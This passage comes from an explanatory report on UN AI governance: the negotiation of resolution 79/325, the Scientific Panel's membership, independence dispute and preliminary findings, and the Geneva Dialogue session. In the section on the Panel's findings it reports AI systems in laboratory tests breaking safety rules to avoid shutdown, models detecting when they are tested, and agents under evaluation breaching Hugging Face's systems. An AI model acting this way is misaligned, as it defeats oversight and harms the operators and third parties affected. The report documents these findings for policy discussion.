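| First revision | 15 May | A declaration on AI governance, which the General Assembly would adopt when the Dialogue met in New York |
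| Second revision | 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision | 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
| Fourth revision | 17 July | A negotiated declaration of common understandings, which stakeholders could also endorse |
| Final text | 26 August | Common understandings, reached through consultations led by the second pair of Co-Chairs |

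In February, the Group of 77 asked for policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks, and a separate track where governments could discuss voluntary commitments and set standards. The proposal for a separate resolution appeared after the bloc had rejected the second revision, so it may have been a concession, but it was later dropped. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) called the proposal a contentious point in the talks and identified the later loss of the declaration as the most significant change between the fourth revision and the final text.

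The United States disagreed. Its delegate said in August that the Dialogue did not need to agree on common understandings at all, and that trying to do so did not fit with a place for "open and frank discussions". Global Partners Digital was also wary of texts that only states negotiate, but because it wanted stakeholders to have a larger part. The final wording instead removed stakeholders' chance to endorse the result, and they can now only contribute views that governments should take into account.

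The compromise is weaker than a declaration. "Negotiations" became "consultations", and the resolution does not specify whether the common understandings will be a document that states approve, a list or a paragraph in another report. But it still commits governments to consultations whose stated aim is "to agree on" these understandings, so a summary by the Co-Chairs alone would not be enough.

### What the developing countries won and lost

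The Group of 77 had mixed results on smaller points. In March it asked for the funding of both bodies to be fully transparent. The second revision had no such rule, but the third required donors' contributions to be public. The bloc also did well on capacity, at least in the wording. Subject (b) was just two words, "capacity gaps", on 4 June, but by 24 June it had grown to 41 words and explicitly mentioned high-performance computing. However, the added words refer to using "existing" mechanisms, so they include no promise of new money. Open-source AI became a subject in the same draft, but there is no public sign of who proposed it.

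The group failed to keep the annual meeting in one place. It had argued that changing the location each year would make it harder for developing countries to take part. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that alternation between Geneva and New York, which the previous draft had left out, returned in June. The group also failed to get a separate track for governments. It had feared that the Dialogue would merely combine existing UN meetings, but the Dialogue has its own programme, although it takes place alongside other conferences.

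The first revision would also have created a standing body, a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would have met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and decided when and where the next Dialogue took place. The co-facilitators removed it on 4 June. Without it, governments have no regular UN meeting about the Dialogue between its sessions, and the Co-Chairs have more freedom.

### The adoption on 26 August 2025

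The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft himself, according to the Assembly's record. He asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt it, heard no objection and declared it adopted. Nine speakers then explained their positions.

Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. The United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4, and so from part of the Dialogue's stated purpose, and from references to gender in the paragraphs on the Panel. Its delegate also rejected "undue influence" by global bodies over AI governance. Kenyan officials celebrated a decision by all 193 member states, and Wanja's article called it unanimous, which overstates the agreement. The UN's press release on the meeting left out both countries' reservations and reported only the statements of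 the Group of 77 and the European Union.

Supporters of the resolution had complaints too. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said that the talks had been tougher than expected and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its priorities, which included "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Iran said more bluntly that negotiators had largely disregarded the group's main requests, including a negotiated outcome every two years and fellowships for people from developing countries. It also insisted that companies and civil society should have only a supporting role, and that states should interpret paragraphs 5, 6 and 8 accordingly. China welcomed the resolution and used its statement to promote its own proposed AI organisation.

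Later in the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It was clearly willing to stand alone that morning, so the fact that it did not ask for a vote on the AI text suggests that it considered the Dialogue's powers weak enough to tolerate.

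## What does the scientific panel contribute, and how independent is it?

Governments created the Panel so that delegates at the Dialogue could start from the same account of the evidence. Its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, without running experiments themselves, and summarise it for governments once a year.

Such a summary is most useful to countries with few AI specialists, which are also the least able to check it. They have to trust the Panel, so its independence matters a great deal.

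### The Panel's rules

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. The UN General Assembly's resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures or specify who decides whether a conflict is serious.

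The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The members produce one report a year, which they present at the Dialogue, and can issue thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, members can tell governments that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but not that they should pass a law about it.

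The Panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' comments on the Panel's work. The resolution gives governments no right to edit or approve that work.

The resolution also does not specify how members should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke wrote that the governments negotiating it settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. (He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.) The Panel's leaders therefore had to work out their own procedures while preparing their first report.

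### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the call for candidates that Guterres announced at the launch, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres chose 40 of them, about one in 65, taking account of expertise, discipline, region and gender, and giving "due consideration" to people whom governments had nominated. The UN announced the list on 4 February 2026, IISD reported, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it later that month.

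The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August, but it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's appointment. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote, which does not mean they objected. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

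The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so her objection to regulation applies more to what the Dialogue might become than to the Panel, which the Assembly was voting on.

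Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov's close links to Russian institutions and his role in managing a leading state-owned bank raised a possible conflict of interest. He is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, according to the Panel's *Panel Members*, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

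Some of the Panel's supporters were already worried about how it would work. The British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

### Who the members are

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members are computer scientists, but the group also includes a philosopher of technology, a specialist in children's rights online, a physicist and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

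The limit of two members per country applies to nationality, not to where members work. Eight members hold posts at American universities, although only two are American. The eight include the members from Iran, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The list of nationalities therefore makes the Panel look more geographically spread out than it is, though working abroad doesn't make these members poor judges of what their home countries need.

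Four members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Several others have founded or run AI businesses. Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI.

The Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and is one of the best-known people warning about the risks of advanced AI. Ressa is a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and has spent years investigating how social media spreads disinformation.

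### A report in three months

The members prepared the report in about three months after their first meeting. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). At a press conference on 1 July, the day the Panel published the report, Ressa said that they wrote the text in about a month and a half and that their figures ran only to May (United Nations automatic transcript). She and Bengio presented the report in Geneva on 6 July.

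The UN had expected the Panel's first annual report in time for Geneva. The members called their report "preliminary", and the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

The Panel's speed led to some errors in the summary. There, the Panel credits automated chemistry laboratories with making materials discovery ten times faster, but in the main text it reports that they process ten times as much data, which doesn't necessarily mean they discover useful materials ten times as fast. The summary also presents a finding about American jobs created since 1940 as a general claim about jobs since 1945.

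The Panel also repeated the outdated count of 118 countries that take no part in major AI governance discussions, citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency. None of these errors changes the main findings, but a slower review might have caught them.

### What the Panel found

The preliminary report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
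- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management, governance and reliability of AI

**How fast AI is improving.** The Panel estimates that the length of the software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The estimate draws on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Over a year, task length would grow roughly threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. A chart that the Panel adapted from the research group Epoch AI suggests that the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024.

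The Panel expected that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because software is unusually easy to test.

Several of the Panel's other figures were out of date within months. The Panel reported that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put it at 94% by September. The Panel's chart of company revenues showed OpenAI and Anthropic earning a combined $72 billion or so a year. Todd put that figure at $100 billion in July, the month the report came out. The Panel also estimated that over a billion people use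 conversational AI each week. OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users for its products alone.

**Who controls AI.** In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. The Panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz and colleagues. They show where the machines are, not who rents them, and leave out any kept secret. The Panel also used Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Companies developed 91% of all these models.

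The Panel concluded that countries are unequal in their influence over AI as well as their access to it. A government that depends on foreign models may get useful services but be unable to inspect the systems or fully adapt them to local languages and needs. Developing countries probably support this finding more than any other, since it describes in scientific terms what they had been saying in the negotiations.

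The Panel found measurable benefits from AI in medicine, farming and teaching, mostly where people had designed a system for a specific purpose and had the staff and services to use it well. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified.

A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows that the design of AI tools affects learning. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutor designed to give hints did 127% better. When researchers later assessed what students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The hint-giving tutor reduced this harm.

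Language is another obstacle. The Panel cited research in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The translation was into or from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

The Panel acknowledged that researchers do not know how AI affects jobs. One American study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Economists' forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

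In one experiment, an AI model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters' views by up to 25 percentage points. The Panel warned that such systems could manipulate people on a large scale. Later evidence suggests that the effect depends heavily on how people encounter the persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

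The Panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that systems in laboratory tests had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

This soon happened outside the laboratory. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Members concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty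 as reassuring. The brief also showed that the Panel can respond to events within months, faster than an annual report allows.

### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

At the press conference, reporters repeatedly asked what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He said that if members proposed policies, their work would become "very politicized", which would damage their ability to present the evidence.

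He argues that scientists can estimate how likely a system is to deceive its testers, but that how much risk a society should accept depends on what people value. A member who had publicly backed a ban might also find it harder to report evidence against one, and governments that opposed the ban might dismiss the whole report. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

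An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting enough action. Bengio answered that the Dialogue had the political task of finding agreement, and that he and other members campaigned on policy outside the Panel. Ressa said "the prescribing" would happen in Geneva.

That was too optimistic, since the Dialogue, like the Panel, can't prescribe policy. The division of labour makes sense if governments use the evidence to make decisions, but in the Dialogue's first year no one was responsible for turning the Panel's findings into proposals.

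The report also separates evidence from advice less clearly than the press conference did. Members wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They suggested that Guterres's proposed global fund for AI "may help", and described a UN-based platform as one promising place for continuing talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. These suggestions are mild, and the Panel named other forums too, but a UN panel that speaks well of UN proposals gives sceptical governments an easy reason to doubt its neutrality.

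Political leaders have already started to adapt the findings. Ressa summarised the report under pace, power and control. When Guterres opened the Geneva session, he told delegates that the science carried three warnings, about speed, power and truth, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also said that AI had reached a billion people in two years, compared with 15 years for the internet. The Panel itself had compared different figures, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

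### The dispute over independence

Two days after the presentation, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown it was independent. They objected that the UN was asking the public to trust the members as scientists without giving them a way to check. They did not accuse any member of bias.

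Their concern about governments is the easiest to answer, because resolution 79/325 does not include a step for governments to approve the AI Panel's work. They had said it was unclear whether that work would be filtered like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel's published FAQ states that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the Panel's members wrote in the report that they had exercised full discretion over the content.

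According to Oweke's account of the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel administrative guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting Panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC and much faster, since IPCC assessments take six or seven years. But governments find it harder to disown the IPCC's conclusions, because they help to frame its reports and approve the summaries.

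Governments still have some influence over the Panel's future. The General Assembly may decide during the review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue the Panel, and the current members' terms end in February 2029. A panel that angered enough governments could therefore lose its mandate, even though no government can change its reports.

The criticism is much stronger on companies and donors. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions or how much of the help was in kind, so it only weakly met the resolution's requirement that contributions be public.

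Members' own interests are even harder to check. Members have to disclose them, but the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues described three approaches the UN could follow. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. They preferred the searchable database, which seems right for a panel with four members employed by large technology companies. Excluding everyone from industry would make the Panel look more independent, but it would lose people who know how companies build and test these systems.

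Tucker and colleagues also criticised how the Panel handled disagreement. Members described the report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. They did not say which points were disputed or how they had settled them. Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on", which is hard to reconcile with members not being expected to endorse every point. She also described it as the minimum level of the members' concern. That may be true of her own view, but readers cannot tell whether some members thought the warnings went too far.

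They also objected that the Panel had warned against relying on developers to assess their own systems, then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They cited the doubling-time estimate, which is not a very good example because METR tests AI systems but does not sell them. A better example is the Panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model finding old software flaws. Its cited sources were mainly Anthropic's own announcement and a post by Mozilla, which had used the model to find bugs in its Firefox browser. The Panel cannot avoid developers' evidence altogether, because developers are sometimes the only people with access to the newest systems, but it could label that evidence more clearly.

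The complaint about priorities is less convincing. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that this reflected the research interests of some prominent members. But the Panel devoted two of its seven domains mainly to human rights, culture and children, and discussed inequality throughout. Their criticism of its method still holds, because the Panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects. The critics also wanted more attention to laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act.

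Other critics wanted the Panel to go further on corporate power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credited the members with confronting the issue but faulted them for not recommending reforms to redistribute control, which the Panel's mandate rules out. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objected that the members had defined AI in terms of what systems can do, which drew attention away from the people who design and deploy those systems. The members could address this objection within their mandate.

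The Panel's reliance on UN staff raises a separate question about its independence. According to Oweke, governments wanted support for the Panel to come from the whole UN system, not just the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with help from ITU, UNESCO and others, and its staff handle the Panel's fundraising. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, promotes the UN's AI policies as the Secretary-General's envoy. As a safeguard, staff who help draft and edit the report take instructions on its substance from the Panel.

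Tucker and colleagues proposed five changes. They wanted the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, keep public records of its deliberations, and present competing views, stating clearly how strong the evidence for each is. They also asked member states and the UN to create a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when Panel members must step aside, and to pool donations and separate the scientific work from the secretariat. The first three changes would cost little and would largely meet the request Britain made in February.

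Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critics' article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The critics disclosed both connections alongside the article, and they wanted the same kind of disclosure from the Panel.

The question of donors returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the Panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest makes it harder for the UN to argue that naming donors is enough, though it does not show that a donor changed any finding.

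### How it compares with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began at the 2023 Bletchley summit. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report's secretariat is in the United Kingdom.

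The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also looks at economic benefits, specialised systems, culture and development. The Panel's members also have a mandate from the General Assembly, where every country could vote on their appointment. This gives the Panel a better claim to speak to all governments, though the Safety Report has drawn on more experts.

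The Panel's report and the Safety Report overlap considerably. The Panel cited the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to act before the evidence is clear because waiting could leave it too late. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wanted the Dialogue to bring such efforts together and to link the Panel with the national institutes that test advanced models. Those links could give the Panel more evidence from outside the companies, which it currently has too little of.

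## What happened at the first full session in Geneva, and what came out of it?

Governments adopted nothing at the Geneva session on 6–7 July 2026. The main result was an 18-page summary, which the two Co-Chairs published on 8 September. The Co-Chairs also opened a voluntary online platform for AI projects, and a group of countries launched a coalition on children's rights at the session.

The Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. At a press briefing in April, López had presented the session as part of a process that should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Tammsaar wanted it to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments wrote the UN Charter.

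### The consultations

From January 2026, organisers consulted governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and technical bodies in thematic, regional and online meetings. Organisations and individuals from every regional group sent more than 1,500 written submissions.

ITU reported that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects.

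The governments' ranking is unsurprising, because most UN members are developing countries and the Group of 77 had pressed for the same thing in the negotiations. Governments may still care a lot about safety, since a ranking shows the order of priorities but not how much more one matters than another. ITU did not say how many submissions came from each group or how close the results were. Respondents also chose to take part, so they are a poor sample of companies or civil society as a whole.

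ITU described continuing the process after July as an area of consensus. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for this. The others may simply not have raised the matter, especially since the General Assembly had already scheduled the New York session.

### Four themes in two days

The Co-Chairs compressed the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 into four themes. The United Nations matched them to the resolution as follows:

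| Theme | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) interoperability |
| Human rights | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight |

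Every subject therefore had a place, but some had to share. Safety shared its theme with interoperability, which took up most of that discussion.

The session took place at Palexpo, Geneva's main exhibition centre. For Monday morning, the United Nations scheduled about an hour each for the opening ceremony and the Panel's report, two hours for government statements and one hour for a plenary that included stakeholders. In the afternoon, the discussions of AI's effects and of AI divides ran at the same time, so a government with one delegate had to choose between them.

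On Tuesday, after the morning's thematic discussions, ministers and other delegates continued with the list of speakers left over from Monday. The two blocks of government statements were scheduled for a total of three and a half hours. That is enough time for 70 speakers at three minutes each, the limit for single delegations at the launch meeting.

The organisers also planned a panel called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", on how the new forum should fit with older ones. The United Nations transcript of the afternoon, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, includes a panel on this question. One speaker argued that AI governance could borrow from two decades of internet governance, since developers train AI models on text from the internet and deliver them through it. Another, a board member of a foundation linked to a large American hospital network, warned against rules written for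 a single model, because hospitals there combine large and small models, systems they build themselves and outside suppliers' products.

### How many people came?

Published attendance counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. At a press conference on the first day, recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), put the total at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, repeated the 4,200 figure in October but gave the number of states as "nearly 170".

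According to CADE, the Co-Chairs gave lower figures in their summary: more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The lowest count comes from the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights organisations. Its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Co-Chairs, at an event straight after the session, spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

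Nobody has publicly explained the differences. The higher figures are probably registrations, because Tammsaar gave his figure on the first morning, before anyone could have counted attendance over both days. The number of organisations also fell between his remarks and the summary, which would happen if some registered but did not attend. The 2,200 may be a count of people in the building at one time, or an early estimate.

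The best available figures are in the summary that the Co-Chairs published two months later as their formal account. By those figures, at least 30 of the 193 member states sent no delegation. Guterres said in his opening speech that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together, but that is the number of countries the UN had invited.

### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres named four priorities in that speech: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

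On safety, Guterres wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Without such agreement, he argued, incompatible rules would raise costs and protect no one. His call for common baselines for frontier AI was one of his most specific requests to governments, but he did not say who should write the baselines.

Guterres used the term "red lines" more loosely than campaigners, who usually mean a list of banned uses. He meant a general rule that machines may inform high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but people must make those decisions and answer for them.

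He wanted international law to ban only one use of AI outright, lethal autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's remit. He acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but said AI "does not respect that line" because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield.

On capacity, Guterres pointed to a network of training centres and a global fund, neither of which was operating yet. On transparency, he talked only about the environment and did not ask companies to disclose how they train or test their models. He repeated an appeal from two weeks earlier for AI companies to publish their environmental footprint and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He said data centres could by then use more electricity than all but five countries.

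### The AI Child Safety Pledge

Guterres's most concrete proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge. It has three rules, which apply to any system that a child can reach:

- Companies should not release the system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.
- Companies should not allow their AI to generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

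The testing rule would require the most from companies. Children can access almost any general-purpose chatbot, so the rule, read literally, covers most of the consumer market. Guterres did not say who would carry out the oversight, how a company would join or what would happen if it broke its promise. The distress rule also depends partly on public services, because a chatbot can refer a child to a helpline only where one exists.

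States did not adopt the Pledge in Geneva, although some reports say they did, and no government or company appears to have signed it by early December 2026. At the press conference on 6 July, an AFP reporter asked whether the Pledge was ready for governments to endorse. Tammsaar hoped the initiative would bring tangible results, but neither he nor López nor Baerbock said it was ready. In August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) still described the Pledge as a proposal by Guterres.

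The confusion probably has two sources. One is a UN news story, which UNRIC republished as *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It reported that Guterres had called "for nations to adopt" the Pledge. A reader could easily think that nations had adopted it, or that the rules were for governments, when Guterres had addressed them to companies.

On 7 July in Geneva, France, Spain, the UN children's agency UNICEF and others also launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) listed 17 member countries, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Morocco. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also counted 17 but included Sweden, which is not on the UN News list. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch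 of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) gave the number as 18, the total of the UN News list plus Sweden.

Coalition members promised to share evidence, develop practical guidance and give children a say in how companies design AI and how governments oversee it. They did not promise to make companies test products before release, although more than 120 organisations and experts had asked governments for something similar. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* describes their campaign, which asked governments to ban manipulative practices and to insist on proof of safety for any AI system likely to affect children. Guterres took up the demand for proof, but as a promise by companies instead of a legal requirement, and none of his three rules covers manipulation.

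Two texts similar to the UN Pledge, but separate from it, followed in November at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference in France. Dozens of countries signed a French-led declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). OpenAI signed a Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children and committed $2 million to the research network of the coalition launched in Geneva, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The coalition had thus begun to attract support within four months of its launch.

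As an example of a quicker method, Baerbock told reporters that India had refused to accept a feature of the chatbot Grok that let users undress women and girls in photographs, and that the feature was gone within a very short time. If her account is right, one government with a large market got a company to change its product without an international agreement. Few of the countries the UN most wanted to bring into the Dialogue have a market that large.

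### The discussion of safety and interoperability

The discussion of safe AI on Tuesday morning lasted almost three hours. The automatic transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that it began with opening speeches, followed by two expert panels of about 25 minutes each. After each panel, governments and other participants took turns making statements from the floor.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who led the discussion with Finlay, said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability", with five things for countries to work on before the New York session:

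- shared terminology
- comparable categories of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for testing AI in many languages

Countries could later move towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates.

Her list brought back incident reporting, which states had left out of the resolution's topics. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that when an AI system fails in one country, no arrangement ensures that regulators elsewhere hear about it before the same thing happens to them. Latvia and an Indian research centre also asked for common reporting. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, wanted the reports to record who was harmed as well as which model caused the harm.

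Speakers had different experiences of how hard it is to make rules compatible. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The two had much more in common than not, and social or cultural differences explained many of the gaps.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, had found the work much harder. His company built an AI model to match different sets of rules to one another, but matching them on general principles was of little use. He gave the example of transparency, which in international technical standards means that a developer can explain how the model works. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer must also be able to produce evidence such as system logs. The aims are similar, but a company could meet the standards and still fail to comply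 with the Act.

Both accounts are plausible, because it is much easier for governments to agree on principles than for engineers to match the detailed controls that implement them. If Ahmed is right, the shared terminology in Bogantes's plan would be useful but leave most of the work undone.

Most speakers wanted compatible rather than identical rules. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, went further and cited civil aviation as a model, since the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. A speaker from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence asked for legally binding minimum standards. Brazil's delegate insisted that states should keep the right to make their own rules, and Pakistan's warned against a system in which a few countries' rules bind everyone else.

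Pakistan's delegate also argued that a country cannot trust what it cannot assess. A regulator needs skilled staff and computing power to check a company's safety claims, so for many governments capacity-building is partly a safety policy. This makes the split in the written submissions look less sharp.

Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, cited meteorology as a precedent. National weather services have exchanged data for more than 150 years and can trust one another's forecasts because they can compare them with the weather that follows. Most uses of AI cannot be checked so simply. A Panel member from Australia's national science agency described a closer precedent, in which AI safety institutes in several countries tested language models by the same method, each in its own language, and compared the results.

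The co-founder of the software company Credal AI pointed to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software that had needed no government involvement. It went from announcement to near-universal use in about 18 months, but its developers had to add rules afterwards on which actions an AI system is allowed to take. A forum that meets once a year would struggle to influence a standard that spreads so quickly, even if its members agreed on what they wanted.

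The programme steered the discussion away from the safety of individual systems. The moderators mostly asked panellists about existing frameworks, shared evidence and the drawbacks of fragmented rules, rather than how to keep a frontier model under control. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report raised safety from the floor, warning about biological weapons and about agents that people cannot reliably correct or stop. No frontier AI developer spoke that morning. The companies that spoke were mainly users of AI, advisers and suppliers of other software.

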